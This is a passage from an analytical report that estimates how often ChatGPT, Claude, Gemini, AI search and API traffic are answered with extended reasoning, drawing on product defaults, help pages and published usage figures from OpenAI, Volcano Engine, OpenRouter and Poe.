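The slider's starting level could matter more than every other assumption about Plus. For example, 80% of subscribers might never touch the slider, while the other 20% split evenly between Instant and something higher. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the share of Plus messages answered with reasoning would be about 10% with a starting level of Instant and about 90% with a starting level of Medium.

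The indirect evidence favours Instant as the default. OpenAI advised Plus and Pro users to keep the slider on a quick setting for everyday questions and to move it up for tasks such as planning, research and coding, which makes most sense if the slider starts low. An Instant model was also the most used in June, and people tend not to change their settings. OpenAI's help page does describe Medium as "Standard thinking", but "standard" more likely distinguishes it from High ("Extended thinking") than marks it as the default.

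Anyone can check this by buying a month of Plus on a new account and looking at the slider before changing anything. The check would need to be done on both the web and a phone, since OpenAI releases features to them at different times. Several accounts would be better than one, because a single account might be part of a test group.

### Whether Instant can reason by itself

If a user leaves the slider at Instant, the reply is probably a direct answer, but the rules vary by plan.

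On ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The "Higher intelligence" setting controls this behaviour, which may use part of the user's reasoning allowance. Counting every Business answer given with Instant selected as a direct answer would therefore overstate the share of direct answers. In most Enterprise and Edu workspaces, Instant no longer switches to a higher level, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

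It is less clear whether Plus and Pro still have automatic reasoning. The "Higher intelligence" setting is not available to these users on the web, and OpenAI tells them to choose how much ChatGPT thinks from the model menu. This probably means that the slider has replaced automatic reasoning on these plans. But the setting would also be missing if automatic reasoning were always on, and OpenAI's answer covers only the web version. If automatic reasoning has ended, the router that Plus and Pro users kept in December 2025 was gone by October 2026, apparently without an announcement as explicit as the one for free users.

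The Instant setting may itself include a little reasoning. OpenAI describes it as giving fast responses but does not state that it generates no reasoning tokens. In August the company wrote that the Think button gives free users access to "higher reasoning", which could mean that the default already includes some. OpenAI also lists GPT-6's ability to start its reply while it continues to think among the features available from Instant upward. Neither is conclusive, because marketing language is loose and a feature listed for a range of levels may not apply to every one of them. Users can't check this in the app, because ChatGPT does not show a count of reasoning tokens.

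It is best to count Instant replies on the individual plans as direct, and to also publish the result with them counted as reasoned. Occasional automatic reasoning would not change the result much. If 85% of Plus messages use Instant and ChatGPT adds reasoning to one in twenty of them, the reasoned share rises from 15% to about 19%. If Instant always did a few tokens of reasoning, a strict count would put the reasoned share at 100%. If those replies were still counted as direct, the direct share would measure the use of little reasoning rather than none.

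When Plus or Pro subscribers use up their allowance for Medium and above, ChatGPT may continue with another available model, and OpenAI does not say whether that model reasons. On the $200 Pro plan, users who reach the limit for the top model, GPT-6 Pro, move to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which still reasons before replying.

### The age of the figures

There appears to be no public figure newer than August 2025 for the share of individual ChatGPT users or messages that get reasoning. OpenAI has published more recent message data, but it breaks them down by such things as topic and type of request. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) covers the use of its large reasoning models, but only by business users, and it reports growth in requests without an overall share.

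Altman's numbers are still the starting point, but they describe a product that no longer exists. The 7% for free users was measured while ChatGPT used a router that OpenAI removed four months later. The figure from before GPT-5, under 1%, may now be the closer guide, since free users again have to ask for reasoning. The Think button is easier to find than the old menu, though, so more of them should use it. With k at 2 and r at 0.5, if 1% to 7% of free users use reasoning, then 1% to 7% of free messages are answered with it. The other 93% to 99% would get direct answers, provided that Luna answers directly when nobody presses Think.

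The 24% for Plus is harder to bring up to date. A slider that keeps the user's last setting probably gives reasoning to fewer people than a router does, but on nearly every message they send. If 15% of subscribers keep it above Instant, send 1.5 times as many messages as average, and get reasoning on 90% of them, the share of messages answered with reasoning is 0.15 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 20%. That is higher than the central estimate for August 2025, even though fewer people use reasoning. The 15% is a guess that assumes the slider starts at Instant.

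These settings may change. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in November that OpenAI plans to merge ordinary chat with Work, the mode in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks. Work has its own models and reasoning levels, and OpenAI has not said which defaults the merged product will have.

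## Checking the defaults of other assistants and AI search

ChatGPT's free plan defaults to a quick model, and users press a button to get reasoning. The defaults for free users of other assistants may be quite different. On Claude's free plan, thinking is on and users cannot turn it off. Google's Gemini app is closer to ChatGPT, with an unlabelled default and an "Extended thinking" option. ChatGPT's shares therefore can't be applied to the rest of the market, and each product needs to be checked separately.

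### Five questions for each product

The check works best on a new free account, before the tester changes any setting.

1. Which model does a signed-in free user get?
2. Does that model reason when the user has changed nothing?
3. What does the user have to do to get more reasoning?
4. What limits apply?
5. What happens when the user reaches them?

What a product does when someone reaches the limit on reasoned replies can change the direct-answer share. Suppose someone wants 20 reasoned replies in a day and the limit is 10. If the product then switches to a quick model, half of that day's 20 replies are direct answers. If it makes the person wait instead, they get only 10 replies that day, all of them reasoned.

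A tester should write down the date, country and device. Help pages are usually the best source for settings and limits, but they often have no date and change without notice, so it is worth saving a copy. When they do not name the free default, a news report or a test account may be the only evidence.

### Claude

Claude's free plan runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Willison (2026) noted this in *Claude Sonnet 5.5* on 28 September, the day the model came out, and Rakt (2026) reported it two days later in *Anthropic propose l’une des IA les plus puissantes du monde gratuitement*. The previous default was Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had given to Free and Pro users at the end of June.

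Anthropic's *Release notes* list no new free default up to 12 November. This is weak evidence that the default hasn't changed, since the entries for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 didn't mention the free plan either. The obvious replacement is Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic launched on 7 October. But a switch to Haiku wouldn't change the answer to the second question, because Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists both models among the six on which people using the Claude app can't turn thinking off.

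Claude may still answer some messages without reasoning first, because Anthropic makes its thinking adaptive. A message such as "thanks, that worked" may well get a direct answer, while a question about a tax form probably gets some reasoning. The settings page has stronger wording for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, on which thinking is "always on at every effort level". That wording does not cover Sonnet 5.5, and even for the other three models it may describe the setting rather than every reply.

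Users can change how much Claude thinks. Sonnet 5.5 starts at Medium effort in Anthropic's apps, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026), and the levels run from Low to Max. A user clicks the model's name, then "Effort", then a level, and the new setting applies from the next reply. Higher effort uses up the allowance faster, which gives free users a reason not to raise it. Low is the closest they can get to turning thinking off.

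The amount of reasoning can differ greatly between effort levels. Willison asked Sonnet 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At extra-high effort, the drawing took 41 seconds and cost 5.74 cents. At Max, the model generated 128,000 tokens of reasoning, which cost $1.28, and ran out of tokens before it drew anything. This is a single prompt at levels well above the app's default, but it shows how little one can infer about the amount of computation from knowing that thinking is on.

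On Claude's free plan, usage limits reset every five hours, and the number of messages allowed varies with demand. Anthropic's *What is Claude?* says users will get a notice when they reach the limit but doesn't mention a smaller model they can continue with, so they probably wait or pay. If so, reaching the limit reduces the number of requests counted without adding any direct answers.

All of this applies to individuals using the app. Administrators of company accounts can choose the default model and effort level for new chats. Developers who use the same models through Anthropic's API can turn thinking off on Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 at effort levels up to High, and they can restrict Sonnet 5.5 to thinking between calls to outside tools. The always-on rule for these models is therefore Anthropic's choice for its app rather than a technical requirement.

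Claude's present default is also recent. In July 2025, extended thinking in the Claude app was a toggle inside a "Search and tools" menu, and Anthropic called the mode without it "normal mode". Sonnet 5, the default model for free users until late September 2026, still has a toggle. An estimate for 2025 that assumed the present default would count many answers given without extended thinking as reasoned.

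### Gemini

Google has renamed the choices in the Gemini app several times in a year, and the same name has referred to different models. In November 2025 the menu offered Fast and Thinking, and Thinking ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model. 9to5Google's *Gemini app adds 3 Flash ‘Fast’ and ‘Thinking’ models, with 3 ‘Pro’* (2025) reports that a month later Fast and Thinking were both versions of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Pro was a third option. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash comes to the Gemini app* (2025) describes Fast as answering quickly and Thinking as solving complex problems. A count of people who selected Thinking in both months would therefore have combined users of two different models.

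Google then separated the choice of model from the amount of reasoning. Shortly before its May 2026 developer conference, it began adding two thinking levels, Standard and Extended (Beebom Gadgets, 2026). By June, the levels had reached users on the web, Android and iOS, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini’s new thinking modes are now free for everyone* (2026). Android Authority noted that free users could choose either level on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

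Standard is the default. Google at first listed it in the menu as "Best for most questions" but later removed the label, so users now see only the option to add Extended thinking. 9to5Google describes this as a change from two steps to one. Fewer steps should lead a few more people to use Extended, though an unnamed default is also easier to leave unchanged.

Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, in a copy from late August 2026, lists Flash-Lite for speed and everyday tasks, Flash for a balance of speed and reasoning, and Pro for complex mathematics and code. It leaves out the two facts that would settle what free users get: which model a free account starts on and how much each model reasons at the Standard level.

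The name "thinking level" suggests that Standard includes some reasoning. Flash-Lite's "minimal" default for developers suggests little or none, but the app may use a different setting. Sonnet 5.5, for example, starts at Medium in Anthropic's apps and at High for developers. Most replies to free users are direct answers if those users start on Flash-Lite with a setting near minimal, but most could be reasoned if they start on Flash with a moderate amount of reasoning.

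People who use Gemini without signing in can't switch models, so the share of their queries answered without extended reasoning should depend almost entirely on the default model's behaviour.

The most detailed limits date from April 2026, when the menu still had Fast, Thinking and Pro. Google AI Plus subscribers could send up to 90 Thinking prompts and 30 Pro prompts a day, and Ultra subscribers could send up to 1,500 and 500. Free users had what Google called "basic access" to both, and their daily Thinking limits could change frequently. When capacity was short, Google could restrict people without a Pro or Ultra plan first. Anyone who used up their Thinking or Pro prompts could continue the same chat on Fast.

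Gemini still has a form of this fallback under the new menu, because subscribers who reach their limit can now continue on Flash-Lite. According to Beebom Gadgets, Gemini can also change the model when demand for Pro is very high. For both reasons, counting the people who select a stronger model overestimates how often it answers them.

### The results side by side

The table gives the date of each news report or, for undated help pages, the date of the saved copy. A cell without a date relies on an undated report from after June 2026.

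| Question | Claude app | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Model for a signed-in free user | Sonnet 5.5 (28 and 30 September 2026) | Starting model not named; the menu lists Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro (26 August 2026) |
| Reasoning with nothing changed | On, and users can't turn it off (2 December 2026); Medium effort (29 September 2026) | Standard level, with an unclear amount of reasoning |
| How to get more | Model menu, Effort, then a level (2 December 2026) | Extended thinking in the model menu, or a stronger model |
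| Limits on the free plan | Reset every five hours; the number of messages varies with demand (25 November 2026) | Basic access to Thinking and Pro (15 April 2026, under the old menu) |
| At the limit | A notice; no fallback model mentioned (25 November 2026) | Fast, under the old menu (15 April 2026); Flash-Lite for subscribers (26 August 2026) |

The table leaves out Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, xAI's Grok, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, which need the same check before anyone assigns their traffic to one mode. Some need more than one check. Meta AI, for example, is available in WhatsApp, Instagram and its own app, which may have different defaults.

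Until someone has done those checks, an estimate should allow for the five answering anywhere from 0% to 100% of their messages directly. If the five handle 30% of all assistant messages, and the other assistants answer 80% of theirs directly, the total share of direct answers is between 56% and 86%. Assuming that the five resemble ChatGPT would give a much narrower range, but there is no evidence for that assumption.

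### From a default to a share

Most people keep the default settings when changing them takes some effort. The best evidence is still from ChatGPT's old model menu, when under 1% of free users used a reasoning model. Anthropic's and Google's help pages explain how to change the settings but give no figures for how many people do.

Knowing the setting is enough only if the setting fixes the mode. For a product whose model can choose whether to reason, three numbers are necessary:

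reasoned share = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of messages sent with the default setting, a is the fraction of those messages on which the model reasons, and b is the same fraction for messages sent with a higher setting. The table assumes that b is 95% and compares an app whose users rarely change the setting with one whose users change it three times as often.

| Reasoning at the default setting (a) | 95% of messages on the default | 85% of messages on the default |
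|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 24% | 31% |
| 50% | 52% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% |

The first row describes a product with a strictly quick default. That default alone is enough to conclude that the large majority of messages get direct answers, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many people switch. For Claude, the value of a could plausibly lie anywhere from the second row to the last, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how often the model reasons by itself rather than on how many people change the setting. Gemini could be in any of the four rows, depending on what the Standard level does.

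An outsider can roughly measure a for Claude. When thinking is enabled, the app shows a "Thinking" indicator with a timer and a section that the user can expand to read a summary. A tester could send 100 ordinary questions from a free account at the default effort, each in a new chat, and count the replies whose section contains a summary. Replies that show the indicator but have no summary are borderline, and the tester should report them separately. The test may take several sessions because of the five-hour limits.

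If Claude reasoned on 40 of the 100 questions, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The choice of questions can cause a larger error. Suppose Claude reasons on 90% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones, and one in five real questions is hard. The true figure is then 26%, but a tester who sends equal numbers of hard and easy questions will get about 50%. Testers should therefore base their questions on a published breakdown of what people ask assistants, rather than choose puzzles that interest them.

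### AI answers in search

Google Search produces AI answers in two ways. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary results for some searches. AI Mode is a conversational version of search that users have to open, and it works much like an assistant.

People can get an AI Overview without choosing to use AI. Someone who searches for information about a medicine, expecting a list of links, may see a generated answer first, even if they have never opened Gemini or ChatGPT. These people are missing from assistants' user counts, and many would probably report in a survey that they don't use a chatbot.

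9to5Google reported that Google began using Gemini 3 Flash in AI Mode in December 2025, on the same day as in the Gemini app. This does not show whether AI Mode reasons, because the same model supplied both the Fast and Thinking options in the app. The 9to5Google report is also a year old, and Google has since replaced the models in its app.

The best argument that AI Overviews probably use little or no reasoning is that people expect search results almost at once, and a model probably can't generate thousands of reasoning tokens while they wait. The argument fails if Google prepares some overviews in advance or reuses stored ones for identical searches, since the model could then have taken as long as it needed.

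Stored answers would also complicate the counting. If a model generates one overview and Google shows it to 1,000 people, a share of requests would give that overview the same weight as a single chat message. For search, an estimator should state whether the figure counts answers generated or answers shown. Answers shown would include some that people scroll past.

If AI search is included in the total, uncertainty about search can outweigh what is known about assistants. Suppose 80 of 100 assistant messages are answered directly, and 100 AI Overviews are added. The combined share of direct answers is 90% if every overview is a direct answer, but 40% if a model reasoned before each one. No public evidence here rules out either case, so search should be listed on a separate line, with the share for assistants given both with and without it.

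## Measuring requests sent by developers and companies

A shop's help chat, a program that sorts invoices and a coding tool may all send requests to a model through an API. Each product's developer decides whether the model reasons before it answers, and users usually can't see or change that setting.

AI companies document the defaults for their APIs more fully than those for their apps, so it is often clear what happens when a request omits the reasoning setting. It is much harder to find out how many requests omit it. The few published figures on use mostly date from 2025, and each measures something different.

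### How a developer sets reasoning effort

An API request specifies a model, contains the input and can include optional settings. In an OpenAI example, a developer asks GPT-6.2 Astra for a short script that transposes a matrix, with the field `reasoning.effort` set to "low". Without that field, the request would run at the model's default effort.

Other companies have equivalent settings under different names. Anthropic calls its field `output_config.effort` and also applies a default when the request omits it. Google's Gemini 3 and later models take a thinking level, according to Google Cloud, while Gemini 2.5 models take a thinking budget, which is a limit in tokens.

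Claude has separate settings for effort and thinking. Effort affects how many tokens Claude spends on a response, with or without thinking. When Sonnet 4.6 was current, Anthropic gave the default effort as "high", but the model did not think unless the developer turned thinking on. Classifying requests by effort level alone would therefore have counted its direct answers as extended reasoning.

### Defaults by model

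The table shows what each model does when a request sets nothing.

| Model | Default | Can the developer turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Medium | No |
| GPT-5 pro | High, its only level | No |
| GPT-5.1 | None | Already off |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Medium | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Medium | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
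| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Unconfirmed, but not "none" | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and older | Off | Already off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Off | Already off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On, high effort | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | On, high effort | Yes, at effort levels up to High |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On, medium effort | Yes, at effort levels up to High |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | On, high effort | Only in part |
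| Claude Opus 5.5 | On, medium effort | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | On, high effort | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On, with an automatic budget | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | On, level unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 (open weights) | Max | No |
| gpt-oss (open weights) | Low, medium or high; default unconfirmed | No |

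The OpenAI rows draw on the company's own guides, Microsoft's reference page (which covers models up to GPT-5.1) and AISI's listing for GPT-6 Astra. The levels for current Claude models come from a comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the oldest Claude models, for which developers have to turn thinking on and set a token budget. The evidence for Opus 4.7 is weaker because it comes from All Things How, a how-to site, but it fits what Anthropic documents for Opus 4.8. Google Cloud confirms that Gemini models think by default but doesn't give a level for each one.

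GPT-5.1 is the only OpenAI reasoning model confirmed to have reasoning off by default, and Claude did not reason by default until the middle of 2026. Every current model with a known default setting does some reasoning by default, though Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite may do very little.

Models with reasoning on by default may still answer some requests without it. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes Claude as always thinking at high effort, but AWS and Anthropic have elsewhere written "almost always". The share of requests answered with reasoning should be close to 100% for Sonnet 5.5, which defaults to high effort. It could be noticeably lower for Haiku 5.5, which defaults to medium and will probably get more of the simple, high-volume work. OpenAI's models also adjust their reasoning to the task, so they too may skip it on some requests.

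Whoever hosts an open-weight model sets its default reasoning mode. The Kimi, GLM and gpt-oss rows describe the service of one hosting company, Tinfoil, and other hosts could set different defaults for the same models. The lightest setting Tinfoil offers for GLM-5.3 is "low", so a developer there can shorten the reasoning but not remove it. For DeepSeek, Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo, the default also needs to be checked at each host before their traffic is classified as answered with or without extended reasoning.

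### When the defaults changed

In August 2025, GPT-5 used medium reasoning unless the developer changed the effort setting. GPT-5.1, released that November, answered directly by default, and GPT-5.5, in 2026, used medium reasoning by default again. Checking the defaults of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would show when OpenAI switched back to medium.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* lists adaptive thinking "on by default" as a change from Sonnet 4.6, where it was off by default. OpenRouter tells its customers that a Sonnet 5 request with no reasoning setting runs with thinking at high effort. Developers whose software is built for direct answers have to turn thinking off explicitly.

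These changes take effect only when a developer moves to the new model. If a company leaves the reasoning setting at its default and sends half its requests to Sonnet 4.6 and half to Sonnet 5, about 50% of its requests get reasoning. If it later sends 90% to Sonnet 5, that share rises to about 90%, even though nobody at the company decided to use more reasoning. An estimate based on defaults therefore requires knowing the mix of model versions in use, not just reading the newest model's documentation.

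OpenAI's top models also no longer let developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers who ran an earlier model with reasoning set to "none" to use "low" when they move to GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so requests that were answered directly are now answered with reasoning. To keep direct answers, a developer has to stay on an older model or choose GPT-6 Sol or Luna.

### Why defaults say little about volume

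People using a chat app mostly change the reasoning setting to get more reasoning. Developers both raise and lower it, and some have strong reasons to lower it. OpenAI suggests "none" for voice, quick information retrieval and classification, at least two of which can involve very large numbers of short requests.

For example, suppose one company sorts a million emails a day with reasoning off, while 1,000 other customers each send 100 requests a day at the default setting of medium. About 91% of the 1.1 million requests get direct answers, even though all but one of the customers use the default. Real traffic can be this uneven, as the Alibaba workload showed, so the settings of a few large customers could matter more than the default.

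Older software can also keep reasoning off. Many developers still use Chat Completions, OpenAI's earlier interface for sending requests. GPT-6 Sol and Luna can call a developer's functions through that interface only if reasoning effort is set to "none". A developer who wants both reasoning and functions has to rewrite part of the software for the newer interface, Responses. Some will put that off, and until they switch, their requests will be answered without reasoning, even though the models' default effort is medium.

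Logs of the effort setting can be misleading too. With GPT-6, developers can change the effort level mid-conversation by adding an item to the input. OpenAI advises them to leave the original effort field unchanged so that the system can reuse text it has already processed, which costs less. A log that records only that field would show the original level, such as "medium", even if most of the conversation ran at another level. Counting the reasoning tokens for each request avoids this problem.

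### Volcano Engine's 18%

The most direct figure on companies' use of reasoning comes from Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models. On 16 October 2025 it announced that deep thinking, its name for extended reasoning, improved results by 31% on average but made up only 18% of use because it added delay and cost. *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (datayuan, 2025), a newsletter post, reported the announcement in Chinese. Volcano Engine's own copy does not seem to be available online, so the exact wording comes from the newsletter.

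The announcement gives no unit for the 18%. The Chinese phrase means roughly "share of use", and the most natural interpretation is a share of requests, since developers set the deep thinking mode for each call. But the same announcement measures Doubao's growth in tokens, so the 18% could be a share of tokens.

The share of requests answered with reasoning depends on what the 18% measures. If it is a share of requests, 82% got direct answers. If it is a share of output tokens, and reasoned outputs were five times as long as direct ones, about 4% of requests used reasoning. If it is a share of all tokens, including long inputs that make the two kinds of request nearly equal in length, the figure is about 17% of requests. If it is a share of customers, the share of requests could be almost anything.

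It is also unclear what counts as using the mode. Compshare's *Doubao豆包模型思考功能参数说明*, a guide from a company that hosts Doubao 1.6, lists three settings for thinking: on, off and automatic. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) explains that the model can turn thinking on depending on how difficult the question is. If Volcano Engine counted only requests with the setting on, it left out automatic requests that triggered thinking. Suppose 18% of requests had thinking set to on, another 40% were set to automatic, and half of those triggered thinking. The true share of requests answered with reasoning would then be 38%.

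The 31% figure is even vaguer, because Volcano Engine did not name the tests behind it in this announcement or say whether results rose by 31 points or by 31% of their earlier level. The company was also introducing a feature to fix the problem it described, which gave it a reason to make the gap look large. Still, a cloud provider has little to gain from inventing low use of one of its own features, and delay and cost are plausible reasons for the low use.

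Zhou Chunmei of the *Securities Times* (2025) reported in June that Doubao 1.6 cost the same per token with deep thinking on or off, so reasoning made a request more expensive only by adding output tokens. For inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the price was 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and a 200-token direct answer would cost 0.0032 yuan. If reasoning raised the output to 1,000 tokens, the request would cost 0.0096 yuan, three times as much.

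Volcano Engine gave Doubao 1.6 four thinking lengths: minimal, low, medium and high. Developers previously had a single thinking mode, so a company that wanted a little reasoning had to pay for the full amount. According to the announcement, the low setting cut total output tokens by 77.5% and thinking time by 84.6% compared with the old mode, with no loss in results. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) describes the feature as a way for business customers to balance performance, delay and cost.

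If that is right, the low setting removes most of the reason to turn thinking off. In the example above, output would drop from 1,000 tokens to 225, and the request would cost 0.0034 yuan, about 6% more than the direct answer. The 77.5% reduction also gives a rough check on the length of the old reasoning. If the answers stayed the same length, they were at most 22.5% of the old output, so the old output was at least 4.4 times as long as the answer. That is close to the factor of five for DeepSeek R1 on Alibaba's service.

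It is not known how much customers used the cheaper settings. A new figure would also be hard to compare with the 18%, because the announcement does not specify whether "minimal" turns thinking off. On the same day, Volcano Engine launched a router with modes that favour quality, cost or a balance of the two. It works with DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as well as Doubao, so on this platform too, the model a developer chooses may no longer be the one that answers.

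Daily use of Doubao models has since grown from over 30 trillion tokens in September 2025 to over 180 trillion by June 2026, according to 中国电子报 (2026). The newspaper's account of the June launch is mostly about coding and agents, including a chip-design test that ran for nearly 18 hours. Companies doing that kind of work are much more likely to accept a delay, so the 18% is not a reliable estimate for 2026 without adjustment.

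### What OpenAI published about companies

OpenAI has far more data on business use than it publishes. *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) includes two of its figures on reasoning, one for employees who use ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, and one for organisations that use the API.

Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 14% had never used reasoning, compared with only 1% of those who used it daily. A person who got one reasoned reply months earlier counts as having used reasoning, so these figures don't show how common reasoning was at work.

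The two percentages give little information about messages. Suppose every message has the same chance p of getting reasoning. The chance that a person has never had a reasoned reply after n messages is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the number of messages per person that would produce OpenAI's figures.

| Share of messages with reasoning (p) | Messages sent for 14% never to have used it | Messages sent for 1% never to have used it |
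|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 196 | about 458 |
| 5% | about 38 | about 90 |
| 20% | about 9 | about 21 |

Someone who sends ten messages a working day would reach 458 in a little over nine weeks, so OpenAI's figures are compatible with 99% of messages getting direct answers. They are also compatible with much higher use of reasoning. If most employees used reasoning constantly and a few never did, the same 1% would still end up never having used it. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish the share of messages that use reasoning.

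OpenAI also reported that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through the API had grown about 320-fold in a year. That growth is the product of three changes:

growth in reasoning tokens = growth in requests × growth in reasoned share × growth in reasoning tokens per reasoned request

Many combinations give 320.

| Requests | Reasoned share | Reasoning per reasoned request |
|---|---|---|
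| 4 times | 40 times | 2 times |
| 8 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 20 times | no change | 16 times |

The last row is unlikely. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December. Very few API requests can have used reasoning at the start of the period, so the share almost certainly rose. But the final share depends heavily on the starting share, since a 40-fold rise would reach 8% from 0.2% and 80% from 2%.

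The average may also reflect a few very large customers more than a typical one. Nearly 200 organisations had processed more than 1 trillion tokens each by then, and over 9,000 had passed 10 billion. If a few of the largest moved a major product to a reasoning model, the average would rise sharply even if most organisations changed nothing.

OpenAI's 2026 follow-up, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, still doesn't report the share of use answered without extended reasoning. It compares the heaviest business users, at the 95th percentile, with typical firms. The heavy users generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker, up from twice as many in April 2025. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, so each of their messages must have produced far more tokens, perhaps about twice as many. Extended reasoning could explain part of that, but so could longer answers or more use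 of agents. The heavy users sent 16 times as many messages per worker to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### OpenRouter's tokens

OpenRouter's data are closer to what an estimator needs, because the platform records every request that passes through it. For each request, Aubakirova and colleagues had the time, the model, the company running it, the numbers of input and output tokens, and whether the customer cancelled the request or the model called a tool. They never saw the text, so for topics they relied on OpenRouter's automatic labels for about 0.25% of prompts, which came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

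Reasoning models' share of the platform's tokens rose from negligible in early 2025 to over half by late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that such models are becoming the default for real work. That may be true, but the share doesn't measure how often the models use reasoning, because it counts all input and output tokens in requests to them. If a developer sends a 20,000-token file to a hybrid model with reasoning off and gets a 100-token direct answer, all 20,100 tokens count toward the reasoning share.

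Reasoning models probably answered many requests without reasoning. Aubakirova and colleagues credit GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 with part of the rise in reasoning models' share of traffic, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers directly unless the developer turns thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash, among the most used reasoning models in the study, lets developers turn thinking off. GPT-5.1, which answers directly by default, came out in the last month of the data. But xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had the largest share of reasoning traffic, and if it reasoned on nearly every request, the gap between the requests sent to reasoning models and the requests answered with reasoning would be smaller.

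Reasoning models probably account for a larger share of tokens than of requests, because programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones and programmers probably use reasoning models more than most customers do. If reasoning models handled half of all tokens and their requests were three times as long as the rest, they would handle 25% of requests. If they reasoned on 60% of those, 15% of all requests would be answered with reasoning. If all requests were equally long and the models reasoned on 90% of theirs, the share would be 45%.

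The study's output lengths allow a separate estimate. Average output grew from about 150 tokens per request to about 400, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the growth mostly to reasoning. Suppose direct answers still average 150 tokens and reasoned outputs average L. If p is the reasoned share of requests, then

p × L + (1 − p) × 150 = 400

which gives p = 250 / (L − 150). Direct outputs may now be shorter than 150 tokens, because a model that only calls a tool writes very little. The last column of the table therefore gives a ceiling, 400 / L, which assumes that direct outputs have almost no length at all.

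| Average reasoned output (L) | Reasoned share of requests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 750 tokens | 42% | 53% |
| 1,000 tokens | 29% | 40% |
| 2,000 tokens | 14% | 20% |
| 5,000 tokens | 5% | 8% |

The 750 tokens in the first row are five times the 150-token average for a direct answer, a ratio suggested by the Alibaba data. The lower rows apply to models that write long reasoning. If the average direct answer has since become longer, which is quite likely for code, the true shares are lower than those in the middle column.

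On these assumptions, models reasoned on somewhere between 5% and 42% of OpenRouter requests in late 2025, when reasoning models accounted for over half the tokens. Both methods suggest that most requests were still answered directly. OpenRouter could probably replace this calculation with a count of requests that had at least one reasoning token, but the study does not report that number.

### Poe's messages

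Poe, a subscription service where people can chat with more than 100 models, measured messages, which are closer to requests. Reasoning models' share of all text messages on Poe grew from about 2% to 10% between January and May 2025, according to VentureBeat (2025). EMARKETER's *Google and OpenAI dominate AI model race while Anthropic and DeepSeek stall* (2025) also describes the figure as the share of user messages sent to reasoning models.

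Like the OpenRouter figure, the Poe figure classifies messages by model rather than by whether the model reasoned. This mattered much less on Poe because hybrid models that adjust their own reasoning were only about 1% of reasoning use. Most of the rest went to models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which routinely reason before answering. So the models probably reasoned on nearly all of the 10% of text messages sent to reasoning models, and close to 90% of text messages got direct answers.

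The rise may have been uneven. DeepSeek R1 alone peaked at 7% of messages in mid-February and fell to 3% by the end of April. If Poe calculated R1's share on the same basis as the overall reasoning share, most of the growth happened within weeks of R1's release in January, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's new models later replaced much of R1's traffic. Poe's figures aren't fully consistent, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 5% of messages soon after its launch but about 31% of reasoning use, which would be only about 3% of messages if reasoning use was 10%. Poe may have measured these shares at different times or used different totals.

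The 10% figure is still a useful check on the ChatGPT estimates. Poe's data came from subscribers, who had to choose a model themselves, as ChatGPT Plus subscribers did before GPT-5. Altman's figure for those Plus users converts to about 8% of messages under the assumptions used earlier. Two groups of paying users who chose from similar lists of models may therefore have used reasoning at similar rates, though Poe attracts people who like to try new models.

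Poe's 10% from May and OpenRouter's 50% from late 2025 don't form a single trend, because they are six months apart and differ in unit, users and the meaning of "reasoning model". Much of the apparent fivefold rise could come from counting long programming inputs, and some from hybrid models that answered directly.

### Whose requests these are

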